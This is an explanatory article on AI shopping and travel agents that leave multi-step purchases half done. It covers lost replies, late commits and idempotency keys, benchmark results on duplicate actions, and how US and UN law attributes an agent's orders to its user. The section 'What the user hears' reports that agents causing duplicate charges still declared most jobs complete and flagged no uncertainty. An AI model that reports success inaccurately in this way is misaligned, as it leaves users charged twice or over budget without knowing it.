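# When an AI agent's half-completed transaction binds its principal

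## What it means for an agent to leave a transaction half done

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or firm, including tasks that cost money, such as ordering goods, booking travel and paying bills. Most of these tasks take several steps. If a fault stops the program after only some steps have taken effect, the person or firm may owe money for a result that nobody wanted. How much they owe, and to whom, depends on contract law, payment rules and how engineers built the software.

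Suppose a user tells an agent to book a trip for at most $1,500. The agent buys a non-refundable flight for $620 and reserves a hotel for $540, which the user can cancel for a $90 fee. It then tries to book a $210 hire car, but the company doesn't answer within the time the program allows (a timeout). The program then crashes before its last step, which was to email the user a confirmation of the whole trip.

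The complete trip would have cost $1,370, well within the limit. Instead, the user has a flight, a room and perhaps a car. If she gives up on the trip that evening, she loses the $620 fare and the $90 fee, a total of $710, and she may also owe something for the car. If she hears nothing and assumes that the agent failed at the start, she may book the trip again herself and pay for most of it twice.

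The program in this story is a *software agent*, which takes actions for a *principal* who does not review each one. Here the principal is the user, though in other cases it is a firm. Such a program today is usually built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. To act, the model writes a structured request (reserve this room, for these nights, in this name), and the surrounding program sends it to another system. Engineers call that request a *tool call*. The reply comes back as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step. These replies are the agent's only information about the car company's booking system, so when one fails to arrive, the agent can't see for itself whether the booking was recorded.

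Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com, already has an agent that can book all three parts of such a trip. The agent, Vayo, books flights, hotels and hire cars itself, even from the rival site Expedia (Seyfferth, 2026, *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia*). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), Vayo either connects directly to a supplier's system or uses the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to make the final payment. A trip can therefore be left half booked without any crash, because the traveller hasn't yet made that payment.

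### Two words with two meanings each

In law, an agent is a person with power to act for another (the principal), such as an employee who signs for her firm or a broker who buys shares for a client. The deals an agent makes can bind the principal. An agent who ignores her instructions can owe the principal compensation, and she has money of her own to pay it, whereas a program has no duties and no money.

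In computing, an agent is just a program that acts with some independence. American law also uses the word for programs, which makes the two uses harder to keep apart. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent". *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum's discussion of how US law applies to purchasing agents, gives the definition, which covers any computer program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". That is broad enough to include a subscription form or an automated stock-ordering system. The definition describes only automation and does not make the program a person who could hold authority or owe a duty.

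"Transaction" is also ambiguous. To a lawyer it is a dealing between parties, such as a sale, a booking or a loan, while to a database engineer it is a set of operations that take effect together or not at all. In the textbook case, a bank's computer transfers $100 between two of the bank's accounts by subtracting it from the first and adding it to the second. If the computer fails between the two operations, the database discards the subtraction when it restarts, so customers never see the money missing from both accounts.

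A lawyer would count at least two transactions in the trip, or three if the car company took the booking, but an engineer wouldn't call the trip as a whole a transaction.

No single system controls the whole trip the way a bank's database controls a transfer between two accounts. The database holds both balances, and the whole change takes effect at one moment. The airline, the hotel and the car company each keep their own records, so booking the trip involves three separate events. Each part of the trip, or *leg*, has its own *commit*, the moment at which the step takes effect in the receiving company's system, whether or not the agent learns of it. The flight commits first and the hotel some seconds later. The airline has not agreed to hold the sale open until the car company answers, and it has little reason to, since it has sold a seat on the terms it advertised.

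A package holiday is different because a single seller promises every part of the trip. Buying through one agent does not by itself create that arrangement, even when the user sees a single conversation. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, completes hotel bookings in the US with ten partners. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* that the hotel remains the "merchant of record", the business that makes the sale to the customer in its own name. The traveller's contract for that leg is therefore with the hotel, however much of the work Google's software did.

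### How the trip can end

Because the trip's three legs have no shared commit, some can be booked while others are not. The amounts below are what the companies could charge before anyone cancels a booking.

| Ending | How it could happen in the trip | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | The airline's website turns the agent away at the first step, and the agent stops. | $0 |
| Some legs done | The flight and hotel go through. The car request never reaches the car company. | $1,160 |
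| A leg done twice | The car company took the first request. The agent restarts and asks again. | $1,580 |
| A leg done wrongly | All three bookings go through, but the hotel room is for the wrong week. | $1,370 |
| A leg whose outcome nobody knows | The car request times out, and neither the agent nor the user has checked with the company. | $1,160 or $1,370 |

These endings can occur together. In the story, two legs are done, the third is unknown, and the user knows none of this. An unknown leg can also lead to another of these endings. If the agent requests the car again, it may end up with two, and the second would put the total $80 over the user's limit. If it doesn't, the user may land without a car. The right move depends on whether the request was lost, the reply was lost, or the request is still in transit.

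A wrong leg is harder to spot because the agent may have received only success messages. Correcting the hotel in the table would cost the $90 fee plus the price of a new room. If the right week is still available at $540, the trip comes to $1,460, which is within budget. If the agent had instead booked a non-refundable flight for the wrong date, a second $620 ticket would put the trip over budget at $1,990.

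Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives a larger, hypothetical case of the same kind. A family asks for a holiday within $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant supplied what the agent ordered. A database engineer could find nothing to repair, even though the trip is no use to the family that paid for it.

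Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a television for a customer who has not said exactly what she needs. To pass, a model had to draw out enough information to justify its choice, so a lucky guess did not count, and it had to buy nothing when nothing suited. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. Because the test covers the choice of product and not purchases that break off partway, the 42.8% failure rate does not estimate how often agents leave transactions half done.

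### Agents that already hold a wallet

Until the autumn of 2026, most shopping assistants found a product and left the payment to the user. On November 13, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay with a token, a code that stands in for the card number, without seeing the user's card details. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a first release limited to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, with a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

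Approval of that kind would have helped the user in the example a little, because she would know that the agent had tried to buy a flight and a room. But she would have approved the flight before anyone could tell her whether a car was available. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually be able to delegate purchases entirely, approving certain amounts, categories or periods in advance instead of each purchase.

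Google went further on price and reach when it made the task mode of its Gemini app free in six countries on November 17. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced the change along with new features that start in the US. These include phone calls to businesses and payment with tokenised cards (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). The app has more than a billion monthly users. Google admits that the agent can get things wrong, and users sometimes have to complete the last step themselves. Users can also set a hard spending cap (Newsroom America, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*). A cap of $1,500 would have blocked the second hire car, but it would not have changed the story's ending, where the charges never come near the limit.

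Agents still handle a very small share of commerce. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October that agent purchases would remain "very small" beside the rest of the company's business over the next four quarters, and in July Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4% of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2% by value (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). If the estimate is right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase, so a $1,370 trip is probably not typical of what people delegate today. The share is also small in travel. AI tools accounted for less than 1% of hotel room nights as of August 2026, and Vayo is open only to invited users in the US until some time in the first half of 2027, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026).

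Some merchants restrict or block outside AI agents. The airline United (2026) announced on November 11 that it would restrict them on its website and app and through travel agencies and aggregators. Its reasons included "unintended purchases" and unwanted use of customers' air miles. Amazon had already moved to block Meta's shopping assistant, Muse. Such policies can leave a trip half booked even when the agent's software works properly. If an agent books a hotel and then finds that the airline won't deal with it, its user has a room in a city she may be unable to reach.

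### What the user needs to know

The next morning the user finds two charges on her card. She pressed no button for either, so she may ask whether the purchase was her act or that of the company that runs the agent. If the law treats it as hers, she can still dispute the agent's authority. She allowed $1,500 for a trip, which may or may not have included permission to buy a nonrefundable ticket before the rest of the trip was certain. A second hire car that took the total to $1,580 would more clearly exceed the agent's authority.

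Even if the agent had authority, the user is bound to a company only if a contract formed with it. The airline and the hotel both confirmed their bookings, though only a program received the confirmations. The car company may also have confirmed, in a message that reached no one. If a contract did form, the user will want to know whether she can get out of it. The hotel charges $90 to cancel. The airline's terms offer no refund, so to get one she would need a rule of law that overrides them.

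Another question is who, if anyone, gives her the money back. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that software agents can probably enter into binding deals for their users under existing US law, with an important exception where the user had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Wagman, who founded an AI company and wants a liability framework that assigns such losses in advance, writes that no rule determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but gets the task wrong. The two positions are compatible because they concern different relationships. A court could hold the user to her contract with the airline and leave open whether the agent's provider must reimburse her.

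The agent could have spared the user this trouble by waiting to buy the flight until it had secured the rest, by asking her before it bought anything non-refundable, or by keeping a record that survived the crash. The remedy for the car depends on what happened to the request. If it never reached the company, sending it again is harmless. If the company took the booking and only the reply was lost, sending it again may book a second car.

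## Lost replies, late commits and duplicate orders

The agent in the example can't tell from the timeout what happened to its request for the car. The agent's own software generates the timeout, so it looks the same whether the car company has made the booking, will make it in a minute or never received the request.

Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests* is a guide for firms that sell its hotels, cars and flights through their own software. It warns them not to treat a missing reply as a failed booking, because Expedia may already have confirmed the reservation and charged the traveller. The warning also covers several kinds of error message. Even a "server error" can follow a completed booking, because the server can break down while it prepares the reply.

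### Five things that can happen to a request

The simplest case is a request that never executed because the network dropped it or the company's server failed before acting on it. The agent can safely send it again.

In a *lost acknowledgement*, the company records the booking but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent can avoid booking twice by asking the company for a list of the agent's bookings before retrying, a step engineers call a read-back. The car will be on the list, so the agent can move on.

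A *late commit* defeats that check. The request is still in transit or in a queue when the agent stops waiting for a reply. The agent looks up its bookings, finds no car and asks again, and then both requests go through. Such delays seem to be uncommon. Expedia reports that 98% of bookings can finish within 30 seconds, while a few take several minutes. It tells its partners to look up the booking if no reply has come after 90 seconds, but its system may return "Itinerary was not found" both for bookings that have failed and for bookings still in progress.

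The company that answers the agent may know no more than the agent does. Duffel, which connects travel apps to airlines, has to send its own requests to the airlines, and those can time out too. Duffel's *We've added a new error code* describes cases in which the airline creates an order that Duffel doesn't know about.

A service can also receive one request twice. Some messaging systems resend a message until they get a receipt, so a lost receipt causes a second delivery. The agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

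The last case is a half-finished batch. Suppose an agent orders four train tickets in one request, and the seller issues two before the connection fails. The user will have six tickets if the agent repeats the whole request and only two if it does nothing, so the agent has to find out which tickets the seller issued and order only the missing ones.

### How current agents handle these faults

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents get this wrong. Li, who works at Microsoft, built a test environment called Limbo that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li gave the agents routine office jobs, such as charging three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. Each set of instructions ended by asking the agent to perform every action exactly once.

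Limbo then injected a fault at a chosen step. Its twelve faults include all five cases above, with two versions of the late commit. In one, the request always takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it. In the other, the delay varies from 40 seconds to two hours. Other faults are plain refusals, such as a message that the service is temporarily unavailable. Agents could look things up, wait, ask a simulated human operator or use a final report to list the operations they were unsure about.

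Li ran nine models from five companies through 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one job. A program graded each attempt against a ledger of everything that had taken effect in the services, so an agent's own account of its work didn't affect the grade. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the service had completed the action but returned a server error, the rates rose to 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones.

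With late commits, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. In one logged run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It followed the usual advice and checked the list of recent posts before retrying. The new post wasn't there, so it published it again. The original went up 90 seconds after the first attempt, which left two copies.

Some agents waited before repeating the action, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute ended up with a duplicate. Most were using services whose listings lag behind events. One simulated platform, for example, warns that a new post may take three minutes to appear. A post that goes up 90 seconds after the agent sends it may therefore stay invisible for another three minutes, or four and a half minutes in all. The agents allowed for the listing delay but counted it from when they received the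 error, as if the post had either gone up by then or failed.

When the network delivered a request twice, the six models produced duplicates in 74% of episodes. The choice of model made almost no difference, with eight of the nine models at 74% or 75%. The agent sees only a success, so it has no decision to make after the fault. Late-commit rates varied much more among the six, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

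Li also calculated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. The choice of AI model accounted for 53% for faults that a read-back can resolve, but 8% for late commits and double deliveries. For those, the rules of the service, such as whether it recognises a repeated request, accounted for 81%. Using a better model therefore helps much more with lost replies than with requests still in transit.

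These percentages describe what happens after a fault, not how often real bookings commit late. They also depend on the mix of services in the test. Only two of the eleven kinds of action that create something new with each request had built-in protection against repeats, though Li thinks many real services offer even less. The instructions probably also made the agents more careful than they would be in ordinary use, because they included a sentence about acting exactly once, which few people would think to add when asking for a trip to be booked. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71% in a matched comparison of six models.

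### What the user hears

Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they had caused. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate. The agent reported the job as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also left the list of uncertain operations empty.

In the trip example, suppose the airline's reply is lost and the agent requests the $620 flight again. The airline sells a second non-refundable ticket, and this time its confirmation arrives. If the hotel and car bookings then go through, the companies charge $1,990, which is $490 above the user's limit. But the agent has received only one flight confirmation, so it calculates that the trip costs $1,370 and could tell the user in good faith that everything is booked and within budget.

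Code outside the language model may repeat the order. Many programs automatically resend failed requests before the model sees any error. When Li added such code, every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicate, however careful the model was, and the share of faulted episodes in which the agent completed the job without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

### Why checking can't settle every case

Li proves that, under certain conditions, no agent can always find out what happened, however patient or thorough it is. The service must treat each request as a new order and offer no way to mark a request as a repeat, and the agent must base its decisions only on what it observes.

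After a timeout, the original request may be lost for good, or it may still be in transit and execute later. Until a late booking becomes visible, every lookup finds no booking in either case.

An agent that reliably finishes the job when its request is lost must resend the request at some point, say within five minutes. If the request is only delayed, the agent has seen exactly the same things up to that moment, so it resends in that case too. If the original then arrives, the user has two bookings. An agent that waits an hour before resending can still create a duplicate if the original takes longer than an hour to arrive.

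In Li's notation, *T* is the time within which the agent finishes the job if the original request is lost, λ is the lag before a completed booking shows up in a lookup, and δ is the time from the timeout until the original takes effect. The agent is certain to produce a duplicate whenever δ > *T* + λ. If *T* is five minutes and λ is two, the agent will duplicate any original that takes effect more than seven minutes after the timeout.

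The proof still leaves an agent a few options. It can decline to resend and accept that the job may stay undone, perhaps after asking a human. If the service guarantees that no request stays in transit longer than a fixed time, the agent can wait that long, allow for the listing lag and then trust what the listing shows. Li notes that few services publish such a guarantee.

A service can also tell customers whether a request has failed or is still pending, if it knows. The proof relies on lookups that can't make this distinction. Duffel's new error code makes it for some failed flight orders. When a customer receives the code, Duffel guarantees that the airline created no order and took no payment, so the customer can safely try again.

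### Labelling a request so that it counts once

The most general remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the agent has to resend the request, it attaches the same label, and the service recognises the repeat. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.) Expedia's version is a reference number that its partners create for each booking. If a partner resends a booking that Expedia is still processing, Expedia replies that an itinerary with that reference already exists.

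Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the first version of the payments company's interface handles repeated keys. Stripe saves its reply to the first request with a given key. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved reply without repeating the charge. If the request's details have changed, such as the amount, it returns an error. Stripe may discard a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and it then treats that key as new. An agent that resumes a broken job two days later could therefore charge a card twice, even if it reuses the original key.

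Li's second proposition is that keys are enough if the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original result when it receives the key again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent then only needs to keep sending the same request with the same key until it gets an answer.

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that it is fairly easy to do something at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by resending until confirmation arrives, but difficult to do both. With an idempotency key, the agent can resend the request until the booking is confirmed, so the booking happens at least once. The service records the key and ignores repeats, so the booking happens at most once. This also works when the original request commits late, because it carries the same key as the repeat and whichever arrives second has no effect.

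To test this, Li gave four of the models a version of Limbo in which every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For late commits it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%.

Li also compared keys with waiting. Software around the model intercepted any repeated request, waited a set time and then checked whether the original had gone through. The table gives the share of late-commit episodes in which the agent finished the job without a duplicate.

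| Safeguard | Success when the delay was always 90 seconds | Success when the delay ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average episode length with the varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
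| Keys accepted on every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting two minutes worked better than using keys when the delay was short and predictable. When the delay varied, even an hour's wait did worse than keys and took about 50 times as long. Li chose that range of delays, so the exact gap would differ for a real airline or hotel. But without a firm upper limit on the delay, some requests will always take longer than the wait.

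Keys fell short of 100% because agents didn't always use them properly. None of the 432 repeated requests that carried the original key after a late commit produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent sent its first request without a key and added one only when it tried again. The service can't match a repeat to an original that had no key, and 68% of these cases ended in a duplicate. In two more cases, the agent changed the key for its second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

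The software around the model can fix these mistakes without a better model. It can create one key for each intended purchase, attach it to the first request and use it in place of any other key the model supplies later. It should also store the key somewhere that survives a crash, or a restarted agent will generate a new one.

### Which sellers accept keys

None of this helps if the seller doesn't recognise keys, and the emerging standards for purchases by agents differ on whether to require them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires a key whenever an agent completes or cancels a checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* page, which covers purchases through ChatGPT, lists the key as optional. Merchants who use that protocol should still be ready to handle one, because OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* asks them to test that repeated requests with the same key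 return the same result.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol has a second safeguard against duplicate orders. Each purchase takes place in a numbered checkout session, and if an agent tries to complete a session that is already complete, the merchant returns an error. This would stop an agent that repeats only the final step, but not one that crashes, loses its record of the session and fills a new basket.

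Some sellers look for duplicate orders by comparing booking details. Duffel, for example, has an error for hotel stays that indicates it has found an existing booking with the same details. This kind of check works even when the agent never sent a key, though it may hinder a customer who wants two identical rooms.

Agents that shop through ordinary websites have the least protection against duplicate orders. Booking Holdings' agent Vayo sometimes books this way, and a web form usually has no field for an idempotency key. The site's design then determines whether a second click buys a second ticket.

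### Being able to do the job and being able to recover

An agent that books trips perfectly on a good connection may still handle a fault badly. To measure the two abilities separately, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each job twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. It then measured how often an agent that succeeded in the normal run also succeeded in the faulty one.

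The main study covered twelve jobs, including a subscription renewal and an international wire transfer, and every fault was a lost acknowledgement. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where an agent had succeeded in the normal run, it recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases. When the software simply retried every failed request, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

The main study used two small models that anyone can download and run, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both are far weaker than the systems now on sale, but a later round with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 gave worse results. Those models completed about 79% of normal runs, and with automatic resending they recovered from only 21.5% of faults.

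That seems to clash with Li's finding that strong models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, rarely duplicate an action after a lost acknowledgement. The results probably differ because different parts of the agent handled retries in the two studies. In most of Li's episodes, the model saw the timeout and chose what to do next. In this part of UndoBench, the surrounding software automatically resent the request up to three times, so the model's judgement played little part. Li's own test of automatic resending is consistent with this explanation.

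Sah and colleagues also found that keys work only when the service checks them. Their agents attached a key to every action that changed something, but only three of the twelve jobs used a service that checked it. On those three, every capable agent recovered and none caused a duplicate. When the researchers added key support to all twelve jobs, recovery for Gemini and GLM-5.2 rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and duplicates disappeared.

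Half-finished changes were much harder to recover from. In four jobs, the researchers interrupted an operation partway through, and agents never recovered by plain resending or by using the standard keys. In one job, the interruption left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and in another it left part of an upload that was missed by the agent's check. Agents that checked before resending recovered in 25.9% of cases, all in one job where the check showed what already existed and the agent could continue from there.

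Li's second proposition assumes that the service resumes an interrupted batch where it left off, so these failures don't contradict it. In Limbo, services with keys did resume, and duplicates from half-finished batches fell from 25% to zero. When a service can't resume, someone has to repair or reverse the part already done, which a key alone can't do.

### When a retry is justified

If an agent resends a booking request without checking, and the original never reached the car company, the user ends up with one car and a test that counts duplicates will record a success. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores the decision to retry separately from its result. It accepts two grounds for a retry: a key that the service is bound to honour, or proof that the original request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds no booking doesn't meet either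 condition, because the booking may be pending or not yet visible.

They take a single decision and play it out in every situation that fits what the agent has seen. For the hire car, the number of bookings would be as follows.

| What the agent does | The original never executed | The original is still in transit | The original went through but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
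| Resends with no key or a different one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Resending with the original key is the only choice that gives the user one car in all three situations. Leaving the order unresolved never produces a second car, but it may leave her without one. Both choices would score equally well on a test that checked only for duplicates.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test whether agents pick the right key when the screen also shows an invalid one. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, received the service's full rules, which stated that a different key gives no protection. Sol and Terra chose correctly in all 40 decisions under every wording. Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 when the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".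 In the other 30, Luna used the invalid key 11 times and left the matter open 19 times.

The experiment is narrow, since it covers only four software-development tasks with one decision each, the researchers chose the wording, and only one model was affected. But a restarted agent may well find several old keys in its logs, including some from other orders. In 11 of Luna's 40 decisions, a misleading label led it to send a request that would have booked a second car in two of the three situations.

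## Why the law treats the software's act as the user's act

The airline and the hotel hold orders in the user's name that she never saw, whatever happens with the missing car. If she refuses to pay, the airline and the hotel must each show that the order came from her and not from the company that runs the agent. Under existing rules, the orders usually count as hers. Lawyers call deciding whose order it was *attribution*, and it comes before deciding whether she can get out of the deal.

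### A tool with no will of its own

In most of the US, the rule comes from the 1999 *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. In their comment on "electronic agent", the drafters describe such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. They reason that people are generally responsible for the results of using a tool because it has "no independent volition of its own".

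Under section 9(a), an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording gives a court little guidance, so the comment gives three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to the buyer: she types her name in an email, her employee types it with her permission, or a computer she has programmed to reorder goods according to stock levels issues an order with her name on it. The drafters admit that this may seem obvious, but they wanted to be sure that no court would attribute an order to the machine.

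Section 9 lets a seller prove in any way that the software's act was the user's. An airline, for example, might point to the user's login, the card token the agent paid with or the provider's logs. A strong security procedure is better evidence than a weak one.

The user could also object that a contract normally requires both sides to intend an agreement, and that nobody intended to buy this particular flight. Under section 14, however, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a human being can also form one. According to the comment, the required intention comes from the earlier programming and use of the machine. When the user asked for a trip and started the agent, she supplied the intention for purchases she would never see.

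Both sections apply to each order separately. Neither makes attribution depend on whether the larger task succeeded, so the flight and hotel orders are each the user's act even though the trip plan failed. If the agent lost the airline's reply and ordered the flight again, the second order is also her act.

### Federal law and the gap in New York

UETA is state law. The federal equivalent is the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which largely gives way in states that have adopted UETA. Under E-SIGN, a court can't deny effect to a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a condition the law firm Proskauer quotes in its analysis of AI purchases. E-SIGN provides no test for attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere.

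The point matters most in New York, the one state without UETA. The state's own Electronic Signatures and Records Act neither provides for electronic agents nor forbids them. A state appeals court has treated E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts as part of New York law. Proskauer therefore thinks that a New York court might fill the gap with E-SIGN's clause on electronic agents, or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. A seller would probably get the same result as in the other 49 states, but with a longer argument and less certainty.

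### The United Nations model

Travel often crosses borders, and UETA may not matter to a hotel abroad. UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislatures.

Article 7 attributes the software's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. Two firms might set out that procedure in a supply contract, or both might accept the rules of a trading platform. If they have not agreed on a procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because its outcome was unexpected.

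UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, attributes an automatic message to the person who programmed the system or had it programmed. That suited a manufacturer with its own ordering software, but a traveller who subscribes to an agent has programmed nothing in the ordinary sense and has little control over how it works. Article 7 therefore refers to the person who "uses" the system. The guide explains that the article is meant for people like the traveller, who use systems run by someone else.

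A court would treat the person with the strongest link to the action as the user. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and any trade custom. In the example, the traveller set the agent its task and stood to get the trip, so she is probably the user. She doesn't need to have known about each step. If the provider had set the agent to prefer a partner's hotels over her instructions, she could argue that the provider had the stronger link to that booking, though the guide doesn't discuss such a case.

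No country appears to have enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's annual report (2026) lists 2025 enactments of its model laws on electronic commerce, transferable records and cross-border insolvency, but none of this one. *From Code to Consent*, Kern's 2026 legal analysis, found no national adoption to study. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) called uptake of its electronic commerce texts uneven and set out a plan to merge six of them, including this one. A separate Commonwealth model law should make adoption easier for member countries, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

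Many more countries have adopted the 1996 law. Kern counts 86, but some adopted only part of it and may have left out the attribution rule. She also suggests that businesses adopt the new model law by contract until their legislatures act, and she offers a clause for this. That would work for a factory and its regular supplier, which can include the clause in a framework agreement, but a traveller who books one room has no such agreement.

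National law can reach the same result without a special statute. According to Kern, the prevailing view among German legal writers is that AI is its user's tool, and that a user is bound by what looks to the seller like her declaration because she showed a general intention to make contracts by setting the system to work. A 2023 law in the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gives legal capacity to "modern technological means", but the owner is still accountable and liable for what such technology does when it trades for a business.

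### What attribution leaves open

Once section 9(a) of UETA connects a record to a person, section 9(b) leaves the record's effect to the context, the parties' agreement and other law. Article 7(4) of the model law likewise leaves the legal consequences to other rules. UETA's preface states that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine", but the operative text does not go that far.

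If the agent asks the hotel whether a room is free, the message is the user's, but she owes nothing for asking. If the agent accepts the hotel's offer, that message is also hers, and she may owe $540. Both messages are attributed to her in the same way, but they have different effects under contract law, whose rules on authority and mistake might also release her.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 7 also preserves any claim the user may have against the agent's provider over the system's design or operation. The provider's terms of service may hinder such a claim. Proskauer found that makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did, and used their terms to ask users to cover claims against them. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, for instance because the site hid them or because they were grossly unfair.

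But she can't use the software as an excuse for failing to meet a legal duty. Article 10 of the model law rules that out unless another law allows it, and the guide extends the principle to breaches of contract. If the hotel's terms require notice of cancellation by Friday and her agent crashes on Thursday, she is still responsible for missing the deadline.

### When the tool malfunctions

Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Everyone agrees where the order came from, but they dispute whether a malfunction means the order was never hers or only gives her a possible reason to undo it.

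If the order isn't the user's act, the seller has no contract with her and has to absorb the cost of the mistake. If it is her act, she is bound unless she can meet the conditions of a defence, such as one under the law of mistake.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should hold people responsible for what their AI programs do. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a person who acts through one could escape liability that she would face if she acted herself or hired an employee. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin propose two methods that the law already uses for people and companies. A court can presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ignore intention and judge the conduct by an objective standard such as reasonable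 care.

They also argue that the law looks into a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, for example so that people aren't afraid to speak. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. For contracts, they conclude that a principal may not object that she didn't know what her AI agent was doing.

The argument works well against the plea "I never saw the order", because contract law already judges intention by what a party appeared to mean, and the airline saw an ordinary booking. It is less conclusive when the software malfunctions. If the test is how the order looks to the seller, a pet shop that receives an order for 101 two-packs from a customer who always buys one may have good reason to think something went wrong. The article is mostly about defamation and copyright, with only a few sentences on contracts.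 Ayres and Balkin also want designers and hosts of AI systems to be held responsible for unreasonable risks, so a user who is held to her order won't necessarily bear the loss in the end.

A 1999 proposal to UETA's drafters took the opposing view and would have kept defences for a program that malfunctioned, was hijacked or operated unpredictably. Sections 9 and 14 do not list these defences, but the comments leave some room for each under other names. Under the comments, the general law of mistake governs most errors made by the electronic agent itself. The comments also allow evidence of forgery and mention the possibility that a hacker intervened.

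The comment also addresses unpredictability. The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for itself. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. A user could now argue that it has happened, but the comment doesn't explain how the interpretation should change. A court might decide that a language model is no longer a mere tool, or it might stretch the definition to include the model and still treat its acts as the user's.

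Proskauer raises a related doubt about section 14. According to the comment to that section, the buyer's intention lies in the "programing and use" of the machine, as if one person did both. But the developer of a shopping agent might program it to favour a business partner whose prices are worse for the user. The user's intention then differs from the developer's, and the comment gives no way to choose between them.

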